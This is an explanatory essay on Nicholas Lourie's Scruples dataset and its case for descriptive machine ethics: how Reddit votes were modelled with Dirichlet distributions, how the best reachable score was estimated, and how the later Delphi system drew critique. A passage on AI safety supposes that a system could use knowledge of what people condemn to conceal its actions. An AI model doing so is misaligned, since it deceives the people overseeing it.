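# Nicholas Lourie's case for teaching machines descriptive rather than prescriptive morality

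## The argument of 2020: predicting what people judge without deciding what is right

Descriptive machine ethics is artificial intelligence research that trains computers to predict people's moral judgments. It differs from giving a machine correct moral principles, because a prediction of what people will condemn can be accurate even if they are wrong to condemn it. Nicholas Lourie, a computer scientist then at the Allen Institute for AI, argued for this approach with two colleagues. In *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), they collected moral verdicts from an internet forum and from crowdworkers (people paid to label data online) and trained language models to predict them.

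The paper opens with a story about a door-to-door salesperson. The narrator recognized an insurance salesperson by the uniform and flyers, opened the door, said "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson could speak, and closed it. A friend thought this was rude. The narrator thought it had saved the salesperson time too, and asked members of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" for their opinion. Members can blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. All seven who voted blamed the salesperson.

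A model trained on Scruples receives the title and text of such a story and has to predict the votes. Its score doesn't change if readers disagree with this verdict, as some will, since the salesperson did little more than knock and "nobody" might seem the fairer answer. Lourie and colleagues call the task "Who's in the Wrong?" and define the answer as whatever a given community would hold. If another forum had read the same story and sided with the friend, the correct prediction for that forum would have been different.

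### Descriptive and prescriptive ethics

Descriptive ethics is the empirical study of what people judge to be right or wrong. Prescriptive ethics, also called normative ethics, is the study of what people ought to do, regardless of what they believe. On its page for the dataset, the Allen Institute for AI pairs descriptive ethics with the question "what do people believe?" and prescriptive ethics with "how should one act?" A well-run survey can answer only the first question.

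Philosophers call the distance between them the is-ought gap, after a passage in which David Hume complained that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Seven out of seven voters blamed the salesperson, but it does not follow that the salesperson did wrong. That conclusion needs another premise, for instance that whatever this forum condemns unanimously is wrong, which is itself a moral claim that no number of further votes would establish. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the later question-answering system Delphi, argues similarly that average judgment is a poor substitute for a system of ethics, since people form their ethics through debate and dissent from the norms of the day.

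Lourie and colleagues also use Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's distinction, from *Moral Machines* (2009), between top-down and bottom-up ways of giving a machine morality. In a top-down approach, designers define ethical behavior explicitly, often in formal logic or as constraints that a program must satisfy. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or interactions, usually through supervised learning (fitting a model to labeled cases) or reinforcement learning (adjusting behavior in response to rewards). Scruples is bottom-up and uses supervised learning.

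A method can be top-down or bottom-up whether its aim is descriptive or prescriptive. An engineer could write out the table manners of a particular country by hand, which would be top-down and descriptive. One could also train a model on verdicts from a panel of people chosen for their moral wisdom, with the aim of getting the right answers, which would be bottom-up and prescriptive. In 2020 Frazier and colleagues built a corpus, which Lourie and colleagues discuss, of 1,387 correct and incorrect responses to situations from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well behaved one. The comic's makers had decided in advance which boy was behaving well, whereas the labels in Scruples are whatever the voters chose.

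Lourie and colleagues cite Komuda, Rzepka and Araki, who compared descriptive and normative approaches in 2013 and argued that descriptive ones may have more immediate practical value. By 2019, other researchers had shown that language models pick up commonsense notions of proper behavior from ordinary text. Lourie and colleagues say they add an emphasis on predicting how a community will react to real-life situations.

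### The steps of the argument

Lourie and colleagues do not lay their reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, but it reconstructs fairly naturally as follows:

1. AI systems that deal with people need to anticipate the norms of the communities in which they operate.
2. What a community judges to be wrong is an empirical fact about that community.
3. The judgments its members have already made are evidence of that fact.
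4. A model can therefore learn to predict a community's judgments from recorded ones, and nobody has to settle which moral theory is true beforehand.

Lourie and colleagues give two reasons why machines need to anticipate norms. The first is reading comprehension. Anyone who sees the title about closing a door in a salesperson's face can guess from social convention that the visit was unsolicited, although the title does not mention it. The second is the machines' own conduct. Lourie and colleagues point to past trouble with dialogue agents and cite work on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it began posting abuse.

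A community's judgment can be an empirical fact even when its members disagree, because the fact is a distribution that gives the probability of a member reaching each possible verdict. If a story splits a forum down the middle, the correct description is an even split. Lourie and colleagues want models to predict when people will be divided as well as what they will say when they agree. This is a real advantage of the descriptive framing, since a system built to output the right answer has to treat minority verdicts as errors rather than as part of the opinion it describes.

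Votes are only evidence of that distribution, and sometimes weak evidence. If 80% of the forum's members would blame the salesperson, seven independent voters would all do so about one time in five (0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21), so the unanimous result does not show that the whole forum agrees. The votes are also not fully independent. Lourie and colleagues note that members can read one another's comments before voting, although the page shows those comments below the reply box. To limit this influence, they counted only comments that replied directly to the story.

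They chose the forum because they wanted real situations. Fiction and published nonfiction probably misrepresent what people run into, since writers record what is worth telling, and examples written by crowdworkers often contain quirks of wording that let a model predict the label without understanding the case. People who post on the forum have an actual dispute and want an opinion on it. However, voters hear only the narrator's side, so a model trained on their verdicts learns how people respond to accounts by an interested party.

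It seems right that a model can predict people's moral verdicts without a moral theory, just as a pollster can forecast an election without deciding who deserves to win. But the exercise still requires value judgments. Someone has to choose which community's judgments to predict, which verdicts people can give, and whether to count everyone's judgments equally. Data on what people judge cannot settle those choices.

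Lourie and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix. They write that sorting behavior into right and wrong is simple and easy to annotate, but that actual norms are much more complex and decisions often have to balance conflicting concerns. To find out what the simple labels left out, they turned to moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that people reach moral decisions by weighing a small number of basic concerns such as care and fairness. If that were visible in the data, a few hidden traits ought to account for much of the variation between annotators. The team had 1,000 additional crowdworkers each judge the same 20 pairs of actions and fitted a linear model based on a few such traits, but it explained little of the variation. They suspect that the random pairing of unrelated actions was partly to blame, so the test doesn't tell us much about moral foundations theory.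 Still, the dataset records who gets the blame and contains very little about the reasons, which one would want when judging a situation that resembles nothing in the corpus.

### Which norms to build in, and how to predict them

The paper's introduction separates two problems that discussions of machine morality often merge. People "must determine what norms to build into systems", and systems need to anticipate and understand the norms of different communities. Lourie and colleagues say their work addresses only the second problem.

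The phrase "descriptive rather than prescriptive" refers to what the model learns. The position of Lourie and colleagues is roughly a division of labor, in which the descriptive part can go ahead while the prescriptive part remains unsettled. They do not argue that prescriptive ethics is confused or that engineers can do without it, and the Allen Institute states on its dataset page that understanding norms involves both descriptive and prescriptive ethics.

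The reason for going ahead appears most plainly on the page where visitors could try out the models, the Allen Institute for AI's *Norms*. Its text grants that nobody should expect to solve fundamental problems in ethics tomorrow. But AI agents already miss "basic, uncontroversial norms", and "We don't need to solve the Trolley problem" to keep them from becoming cyberbullies or treating people unfairly. (The trolley problem is the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.)

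One of the page's two models compares two actions and predicts which one crowdworkers would find less ethical. For "Volunteering at my school" against "Fighting with my sibling", its output implies that an expected 96% of workers would pick the fight. The other model predicts the forum's verdict on a story. For a two-sentence sample from someone who always forgets to text friends back, the expected vote is split, with about 40% blaming the author, 31% the other party and 19% nobody.

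The trolley remark is persuasive for cases like the fight, but even there prediction alone does not stop a chatbot from bullying anyone. Somebody has to add a rule that the chatbot should avoid what most people would condemn, and that rule is prescriptive. The rule raises little objection when it forbids a gratuitous insult, since nearly every moral theory and community would endorse the result. It gives no useful guidance about the person who forgets to text back, and it would do harm in a community where most people approve of cruelty. The strength of the practical argument therefore depends on how many of the situations a system meets are uncontroversial. Lourie and colleagues' own data somewhat weaken the argument, since one of their main findings is that many everyday situations divide people.

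They also connect the work to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems. They write that people have long seen the need to align AI with human interests, citing I. J. Good's 1966 suggestion that an "intelligence explosion" was possible, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In their ethics statement, they call ethical understanding critical to the long-term success of beneficial AI. The connection takes up only one paragraph in a survey of related work, and they don't argue that the ability to predict forum verdicts would make a much more capable model any safer. Knowing what people condemn is plausibly necessary for respecting their wishes, but it is clearly not sufficient, because a system could use the same knowledge to hide what it was doing.

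Scruples cautions that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and urges practitioners to consider the norms of their own users' communities and the consequences of any model or dataset before deploying it. It describes its code, models and data as products of ongoing research that nobody should deploy without careful evaluation. It does not present the forum's norms as the correct ones for a product. An organization that wants to build moral judgment into a service has to decide for itself which norms are right for that use, because the is-ought gap means that a prediction of people's opinions is not by itself a reason to act on them.

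### Lourie's part in it

The record of Lourie's views on machine morality consists only of a co-authored paper, an unsigned demonstration page and a code repository. Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi posted the paper on 20 August 2020 and revised it the following March. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI, published it in its proceedings in May 2021. Lourie is the first author, which in computer science usually indicates the largest share of the work, but the paper does not separate his opinions from those of his colleagues, so "Lourie's case" is shorthand for a position the three put forward together. Delphi later drew on the Scruples data and on a language model Lourie had helped to build, but he did not co-author it.

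Underline's short biography, *Nicholas Lourie*, lists machine ethics among several topics Lourie worked on at the Allen Institute, along with common sense and the evaluation of language systems. He then applied deep learning to financial markets at Two Sigma Investments before starting a doctorate at New York University.

His recent papers concern how to run and interpret machine learning experiments. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined scaling laws, the formulas that researchers use to predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. They found that results on specific tasks closely fit a linear law only 39% of the time. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) deals with hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training begins. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) combined the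 two subjects in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They found that scaling laws do hold in small models, but researchers can see them only after tuning the hyperparameters thoroughly. With 4 configurations per model size they saw no law, and with 256 they obtained an accurate one. Perhaps the only thing that carries over from Scruples is an interest in the best possible score, which the 2020 paper had to estimate for a task on which people disagree.

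The bibliography *Nicholas Lourie* lists at least 17 papers from 2018 to 2025, and only Scruples has a title about ethics. No later statement by Lourie on machine morality has come to light, so it is unknown whether he would still defend the argument as he made it in 2020.

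## Scruples: how disagreement was measured and learned, 2018 to 2021

Predicting how a community divides over a case takes many cases with several votes on each. Scruples consists of the Anecdotes, which are real disputes told in full, and the Dilemmas, which are pairs of short actions. Lourie and colleagues added the Dilemmas partly because the Anecdotes were so hard for the models of the time.

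### The Anecdotes and the Dilemmas

The Anecdotes come from posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole between November 2018 and April 2019. Voters there type an abbreviation into a comment, and Lourie and colleagues wrote rules that convert the abbreviations into the five verdicts that the models predict. The rules convert NTA, for "not the asshole", into "the other party is wrong", which is not quite exact because NTA literally means only that the author isn't at fault. The conversion is reasonable, since the forum has a separate abbreviation for cases where nobody is at fault, but some of the seven people who voted on the salesperson may have meant only that the narrator did nothing wrong.

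People often edit their posts after reading the replies, so the edited text could reveal the verdict. The team used the original wording, which a bot on the forum preserves, and discarded posts if they could not find it. They also checked 625 comments by hand and found that the rules recovered the verdicts with an average F1 of 0.92, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels that the rules find.

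The forum also gives each post one official verdict. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), a bot takes it from the highest-scored comment after 18 hours. Lourie and colleagues instead counted each direct reply to the post as one vote, which preserves minority verdicts but leaves out readers who only upvoted or downvoted.

The dataset contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments. The average is 19 judgments per story, but the median is eight, because a few stories attracted thousands of votes. If one of eight voters changes their mind, the recorded split moves by 12.5 percentage points, so the split is a rough estimate for half of the stories. In the development set (stories that researchers use to tune a model before its final test), voters blamed the other party in 54.4% of judgments, the story's author in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9%, and everybody in 4.8%.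 They asked for more information in the remaining 2.1%.

For the Dilemmas, the team extracted a short phrase from each story's title, such as "not offering to pick up my friend", and paired the phrases at random. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the less ethical action in each pair. The team collected ten judgments for each pair in the development and test sets to estimate how well people do at the task. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The paper reports 10,000 pairs, but its count of verbs implies more than 20,000 in the training set alone. Delphi's developers later reused the Dilemmas data.

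Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues made the opposite choice in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Their ETHICS dataset includes Reddit stories only if they had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and they set aside about 1,000 contentious stories for a separate test.

### Separating a split community from an unsure model

If a model gives the verdict "author" a probability of 0.72, this could mean two things, as the Allen Institute for AI points out on its demonstration page. Perhaps 72% of people blame the author, or perhaps everyone agrees about the case and the model is only 72% sure that they blame the author. Someone using the forecast would want to know which, because more training data could reduce the model's uncertainty but would not reduce real disagreement among people.

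Ordinary classifiers have trouble telling contentious stories from clear ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether their models' uncertainty could separate the two. On a scale where 50% is chance, the best model scored 69% and the other two scored 58% and 56%.

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which exponentiates each verdict's raw score and divides it by the total so that the results add up to 1. Lourie and colleagues kept the exponentiated scores, called alphas, and left out the division. The alphas define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all the ways the votes could divide. Each verdict's expected share is its alpha divided by the sum of the alphas, as in a softmax. A higher sum means a more confident forecast, which is information that a softmax discards.

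The alphas can be thought of as counts of imaginary votes. With only two verdicts, alphas of 72 and 28 describe a community that almost certainly splits about 72 to 28. Alphas of 0.072 and 0.028 give the same average split, but they describe a community that is nearly unanimous, with a 72% chance that its verdict goes against the author.

During training, the model adjusts the alphas to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. This probability is called the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood, and using it means replacing a single line of code. The probability that the first vote goes to a verdict is that verdict's alpha divided by the sum of the alphas. Each vote then adds 1 to the sum and to the alpha of the verdict it was cast for. For example, if the model forecasts 80% for the verdict against the salesperson and the sum is very large, the probability of all seven votes going that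 way is 0.21, the same as for independent voters. If the sum is 1, the probability is (0.8 × 1.8 × … × 6.8) / (1 × 2 × … × 7), or 0.58. Training therefore lowers the sums for stories whose votes are often lopsided in ways the text doesn't reveal.

In one example on the Allen Institute for AI's page, "Volunteering at my school" is compared with "Fighting with my sibling", and the alphas are 0.58 and 12.40. The expected share of workers who find fighting worse is therefore 12.40 / 12.98, or about 96%, with a standard deviation of under 6 percentage points. Three votes for volunteering as the worse action would lower the expected share only to 78%.

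For the person who never texts back, the five alphas add up to only 2.9. The alpha for "author" is 1.15, which gives the 40% mentioned earlier, but the standard deviation is about 25 points. Three votes against the author would raise the forecast to 70%. The 40% is therefore a weak guess, based on two sentences that gave the model very little information, and it doesn't show that the forum is divided about texting.

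This solution is elegant, but the evidence that it improves predictions is limited. Lourie and colleagues compared it with an ordinary softmax trained on the average of the votes instead of the majority verdict. The two methods tied on the development sets, with losses of 1.027 on the Anecdotes and 0.570 on the Dilemmas. Both use all of the votes, which seems to be why they improve on majority-vote training. Those losses depend only on the expected shares, so they don't measure whether the sums are informative. The team plotted two cases to illustrate the sums but did not report whether forecasts with high sums were more accurate.

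### The best possible score

The loss in these comparisons is cross-entropy. For each story, it is calculated by multiplying the actual share of each verdict by the natural logarithm of its predicted share, adding up the results and reversing the sign. A lower loss is better, and a confident wrong forecast increases the loss a lot.

A perfect forecast has a loss of zero only when voters are unanimous. If 70% of voters blame the author and 30% the other party, a predictor that gives exactly those probabilities has a loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. One that puts 99% on the author has a loss of 1.39, even though it picked the majority verdict. A model's loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how divided the voters were.

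Lourie and colleagues wanted to compare their models with an oracle that knows the true split on every story, though not how each person will vote. Nobody has that oracle, since eight votes do not reveal the true split, but its score can be estimated. Their estimator is called BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus, and Lourie and colleagues describe it in an appendix:

1. Find the Dirichlet distribution that makes the vote counts across the whole dataset most probable. It describes how opinion typically divides.
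2. For each story, add its own votes to the parameters of that distribution. This gives a range of plausible true splits, which is wide if the story has few votes.
3. Draw one split per story from these ranges and score it against the actual votes, as if it were a prediction.
4. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

Because of the shared distribution in the first step, a story with seven votes out of seven does not count as certainly unanimous.

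The team tested BEST on simulated data, where they knew the oracle's true score. Its error for cross-entropy was 0.1% on data resembling the Anecdotes, 1.1% with only three votes per case, and 0.4% when the true splits came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of one. The largest error for any measure was 3.1%, for F1 with three votes. These errors are small, but the simulated votes all met BEST's main assumption, that people judge independently. BEST also assumes that the number of votes on a case is unrelated to how they split, which is doubtful on a forum where outrageous stories presumably attract more votes.

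### Are the votes independent?

Voters on the forum can read one another's comments, and they rarely have to wait long for one. The eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the original post, according to moderators' data for November 2022 to April 2023 reproduced on the page *amitheasshole flairs*.

Seeing other people's verdicts changes some minds. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from the same forum. In one group, participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw how the forum had split, and answered again. Their judgments weakened 15.9% of the time, meaning that they switched verdicts or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. The effect was concentrated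 among people who learned they were in the minority, whose judgments weakened 27.3% of the time. Participants saw only percentages, not arguments, so comments could well be more persuasive. But they had already committed to a verdict, and most kept it.

Evidence from the forum itself is more mixed. In *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) examined what happens when the official verdict appears after 18 hours. In 800 threads, the 50 comments just after that moment had a significantly different mix of verdicts from the 50 just before. However, much of the change came from people commenting without giving a verdict. The overall level of disagreement stayed roughly stable, and latecomers did not converge on the official answer. This is some evidence against a strong bandwagon effect, but only for the official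 label. Commenters could already read one another's verdicts before the 18-hour mark, so the comparison cannot show that they judged independently.

So the assumption is probably false, though nobody has measured by how much for Scruples. If voters lean towards the comments they have read, threads end up more one-sided than the members' private opinions. BEST would treat that one-sidedness as a property of the story, but a model given only the text could not predict which way the early comments pushed voters. BEST's estimate of the lowest reachable loss would then be too low, and the models could not fully close the gap. Contrarian voters would bias the estimate upwards.

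The same problem affects the Dirichlet-multinomial layer. In its formula, each vote makes another like it more probable. This fits a model learning about a community of independent voters, but it fits equally well voters who copy those before them, a process mathematicians call a Pólya urn. Because both produce identical patterns of votes, vote counts alone are not enough to tell whether a low sum of alphas reflects herding or the model's uncertainty.

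### What the models of 2020 achieved

Lourie and colleagues trained several simple classifiers and two language models, BERT and its improved version, RoBERTa. RoBERTa with the Dirichlet layer had the lowest loss on both parts of the test data. These results are for small models from 2020 and don't show what current systems can do.

| Test set | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Anecdotes: F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: F1 |
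|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every verdict | 1.609 | – | 0.693 | – |
| BERT + Dirichlet | 1.063 | 0.259 | 0.593 | 0.737 |
| RoBERTa + Dirichlet | 1.030 | 0.302 | 0.566 | 0.783 |
| Humans | – | 0.490 | – | 0.804 |
| BEST | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.498 | 0.846 |

F1 here uses only the most likely verdict and averages equally over the possible verdicts, so on the Anecdotes the rare "more information" counts as much as the common "other". The human scores are well below BEST because a person's own opinion often differs from the majority's. There is no human cross-entropy because it is hard to get people to state a whole distribution.

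On the Anecdotes, the fall in loss from 1.609 to 1.030 overstates RoBERTa's progress, because 1.609 is very easy to beat. Always predicting the overall frequencies (54.4% for the other party, 29.8% for the author and so on), without reading the stories, would give a loss of about 1.13. This is approximate because the frequencies give more weight to stories with many votes. Starting from 1.13, RoBERTa covered about a quarter of the distance to BEST. On the Dilemmas, it covered about two thirds of the distance from an even guess to BEST.

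The Allen Institute for AI's public leaderboard for the Anecdotes lists only the team's own two models, so it doesn't show whether later models did better. Later papers have used the same forum to study larger models. One of them, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), compares the distributions of model and human judgments but keeps only two of the five verdicts.

### Long stories or moral judgment?

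The same model came close to human performance on pairs of short actions but did poorly on full anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty might come from having to understand complex narratives, more than from failing to learn basic ethical judgments. The anecdotes average about 410 words and punctuation marks. Their characters do several things, with reasons and excuses for each, and a reader has to work out who did what before judging anyone.

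On this reading, the models could make the moral judgments but could not understand the stories. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the two tasks differ in much more than length. The Anecdotes have five possible verdicts, two of which account for most of the votes, while the Dilemmas have two. Forum members judged the stories, and paid workers judged the pairs. Deciding which of two unrelated acts is worse is also different from assigning blame between people in a quarrel. A cleaner test would have kept the voters and the verdicts fixed and replaced each story with a short, accurate summary.

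It is also unclear how much moral judgment the Dilemmas require. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached an F1 of 0.643 on them, against 0.505 for random guessing. On the Anecdotes, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance. Some verbs in the Dilemmas strongly predict the answer by themselves. Workers chose the action with "ruining" as the less ethical one in 92 of 110 cases, and the action with "lying" in 132 of 180. They also chose the action with "helping" as less ethical in 162 of 246 cases, presumably because many of those phrases began with "not". RoBERTa did much better than the word counter, so it had learned more than a list of bad verbs. Still, a score near the human level on this task is weak evidence that a model has mastered the basics of ethics.

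The ETHICS results give another reason to doubt that narrative length alone explains the difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues tested RoBERTa on a mixture of one- or two-sentence scenarios and Reddit stories of up to six paragraphs. It classified 90.4% correctly, but only 63.4% of examples selected to be hard for models. They warn that some of the stories are longer than such models can take in, so length did matter. But if a model classifies long stories fairly well when nearly all voters agree, and badly when many of them don't, the disagreement itself may be part of the difficulty. The comparison is loose because their task had only two answers. Given both sets of results, I think narrative length was one obstacle among several, and neither team isolated its effect.

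### Looking for the sources of disagreement

Random pairing also limited the team's attempt to find out why people disagree, in which 1,000 additional workers judged the same 20 pairs of actions. Lourie and colleagues used latent trait analysis, which gives each worker a position on a few hidden scales. Each pair has a weight for every scale, and the weighted sum of a worker's positions determines the probability that the worker picks one action over the other.

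These scales may have explained little partly because the team compared them with a demanding baseline, a model that reproduces exactly how often each complete set of 20 answers occurred. There were 1,048,576 possible sets and only 1,000 workers, so most workers probably gave a set of answers that nobody else gave. A model that memorizes those sets fits almost perfectly, and a handful of traits would fall far short of it even if the traits were real. The forecasts that Scruples makes possible therefore estimate how many people will dissent, but they don't show whether the dissenters share a principle or each have their own reason.

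## Delphi and the objection that predicting moral judgments prescribes them, 2021 to 2025

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI opened a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a short moral verdict. The system, Delphi, returned "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Its developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, but critics objected that a machine that labels actions right or wrong is prescribing morality.

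Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) first described Delphi in a preprint, which they rewrote in 2022 under the title *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues), followed in 2025. All three author lists include Le Bras and Choi, who wrote Scruples with Lourie, but not Lourie himself.

### What Delphi took from Lourie's work

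Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1,670,620 moral judgments that the team assembled from five existing datasets. One of these was Scruples, whose Dilemmas supplied 28,296 examples, or 1.7%. (This count is further evidence that the Dilemmas contain more pairs than the Scruples paper reports.) The team used these examples to train a mode in which Delphi compared two actions and picked the more acceptable one. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues moved this mode to an appendix because comparison was not Delphi's intended use. The 2025 article also sets Scruples aside and concentrates on the other four sources.

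Delphi handled disagreement differently from Scruples. For each pair of actions, it output "action 1" or "action 2" without predicting how the workers' judgments would split. Jiang and colleagues list as an open question whether machines could learn to produce "distributional moral opinions", though Scruples had trained models to do that in 2020, at least for its own two tasks.

Lourie's other contribution was UNICORN, the model from which the team trained Delphi. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), Lourie, Le Bras, Choi and Chandra Bhagavatula, who also worked on Delphi, trained T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Some of the questions ask for the most plausible ending to a short passage, and others test knowledge of physical objects or social situations. They found that a model usually does best on a new task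 if it first trains on several related datasets and then on the new task alone. Delphi's training followed the same order, with the Norm Bank last.

The Delphi team wanted a model with common sense because many moral judgments depend on it. Judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what a live wire does. But starting from UNICORN made very little difference. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi from plain T5-11B instead, its accuracy at separating unacceptable actions from the rest fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, and its accuracy on yes/no statements stayed at 98.0%.

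### How Delphi works and how well it did

Delphi classifies an action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and outputs a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement, it outputs agreement or disagreement, such as "no, women can" in response to "women cannot be scientists". Added context can change the result. Delphi outputs "wrong" for "killing a bear", "okay" for killing one to save a child, and "wrong" for killing one to please a child.

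About 87% of the Norm Bank comes from a dataset called Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday situations. One rule is that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. The Delphi team turned each rule into an average of about five examples by rephrasing it as a question, adding the situation it came from, or reversing the judgment so that the model would learn to disagree. The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples therefore represent far fewer decisions by people.

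Jiang and colleagues report in 2025 that Delphi was right 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. All of these models are now several generations old. The figures for Delphi and GPT-3 already appear in the 2022 version, whose more detailed results show that the 92.8% and the 60.2% were measured differently. Delphi's figure averages two scores from crowdworkers, who judged whether its phrases were plausible, while GPT-3's averages two automatic scores, for which it had to pick the right class. On single actions, GPT-3 without examples scored 52.3%, below the 66.1% for a program that always gives the more common answer. This suggests that GPT-3 had trouble with the format of the task as well as with its moral content. GPT-3's 82.8% is the fairer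 comparison, and Delphi still clearly beats it.

The team also wrote 259 situations with added context, to see whether Delphi could handle cases unlike its training data. Delphi got 88.7% of them right. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1% over GPT-3, but that is for GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt. GPT-3 did better with three examples, scoring 75.4%, which reduces Delphi's lead to 13.3 points.

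They conclude from such results that AI systems need explicit teaching from "moral textbooks" like the Norm Bank. One of their own experiments weakens this conclusion, because a model trained on only 0.1% of the examples (about 1,400) was already 86.9% accurate. It seems to have learned most of what it needed from ordinary text, and the examples may mainly have taught it which answers would be marked correct.

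Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labeled practicing drums "okay" at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. It also rated torturing a cat "if others don't see it" and genocide "if it creates jobs" as acceptable. No community holds these views, so these outputs are errors even by a purely descriptive standard.

### The argument from Rawls

The Delphi team gave a technical and an ethical reason for training on examples instead of programming in moral principles. The technical reason was that machines had trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. The ethical reason, which Jiang and colleagues gave in 2022, was that society has not agreed on general principles of morality, so scientists who chose some to build in would be imposing their own values, which is not a proper role for scientists alone. The 2025 article makes the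 more modest claim that learning from many people's judgments reduces the influence of the researchers' values, and concedes that complete neutrality may be impossible.

Jiang and colleagues took Delphi's philosophical basis from John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. A philosopher would collect people's judgments of many cases, look for shared patterns, and state those patterns as general principles that could be extended to new cases. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this procedure, which they say is useful whether or not objective moral truths exist.

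The comparison is only partly apt. Rawls asked for the considered judgments of competent judges, people who are informed, reasonable and alert to their own biases, whereas the Norm Bank relies on whichever crowdworkers took the job. Rawls also meant his procedure to produce principles that people could read and criticize, but Delphi produces more verdicts, and any patterns it has found are hidden in its 11 billion parameters.

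Rawls later changed the method. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles and common judgments correcting each other until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. The Delphi team agree that learned judgments need correction by principles, because crowdworkers can share the same prejudices.

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues tested a prototype of this kind, Delphi-Hybrid. It works in four steps:

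1. It splits an event into parts and rewords it. "Mass genocide for greater good", for instance, contains both "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's judgment of each part and each rewording, and adds judgments from rules such as "do not kill", based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert.
3. It marks the pairs of judgments that are inconsistent with each other.
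4. A solver searches for the combination that keeps as much weight, and leaves as few inconsistent pairs, as possible. A majority vote among the remaining judgments gives the verdict.

The genocide example receives a negative judgment, as it should. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions that had been hard for Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

The rules in this system are weaker than the phrase "top-down constraints" suggests. Delphi's judgment of the whole event has a weight of 3 and each rule-based judgment has a weight of 1, so a single rule cannot override it. The team chose these weights because they worked well on development data, and it scored the hard questions by the majority view of five annotators. Whether a rule had improved the system therefore still depended on what most annotators thought, whereas in Rawls's method a principle of justice can sometimes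 show that most people are wrong.

Delphi is much more ambitious than Scruples, which forecasts the votes of a particular group. Delphi's yes/no answers are supposed to reflect whether "general society" agrees, and its developers wrote of teaching machines a "moral sense".

### The critique by Talat and colleagues

The most detailed critique is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). It extends their 2021 response to Delphi, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, to any system that generates moral judgments from text. Its main argument has four steps.

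The objection begins with the claim that calling an action wrong means holding that people ought not to do it, so a system that outputs such judgments is engaged in normative ethics even if its data only describe opinions. Talat and colleagues accept that a representative collection of judgments might be useful for descriptive ethics, but researchers would then have to justify it as they would any new way of studying people, by comparing it with surveys, behavioral experiments and other established methods.

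If the output is a verdict, training on many people's judgments treats the prevailing view as correct. Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Those guesses could be checked on a scale, but moral judgments have no such check, and the majority can be badly wrong. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which majorities in parts of Europe accept and which a model trained on those majorities' judgments could learn.

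Talat and colleagues also argue that a system that turns existing opinion into verdicts leaves no room for the dissent that changes moral attitudes. Most people once accepted slavery, and attitudes changed because some people argued against it. Talat and colleagues call such a system "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or object.

The last step of the objection concerns responsibility. A crowdworker can, at least in principle, answer for a judgment. But Delphi recombines thousands of judgments into new ones that no crowdworker made or knows about, and the program cannot answer for them. If a company built such a model into an automated system, people affected by a decision might not be able to find out which moral judgment lay behind it, let alone contest it.

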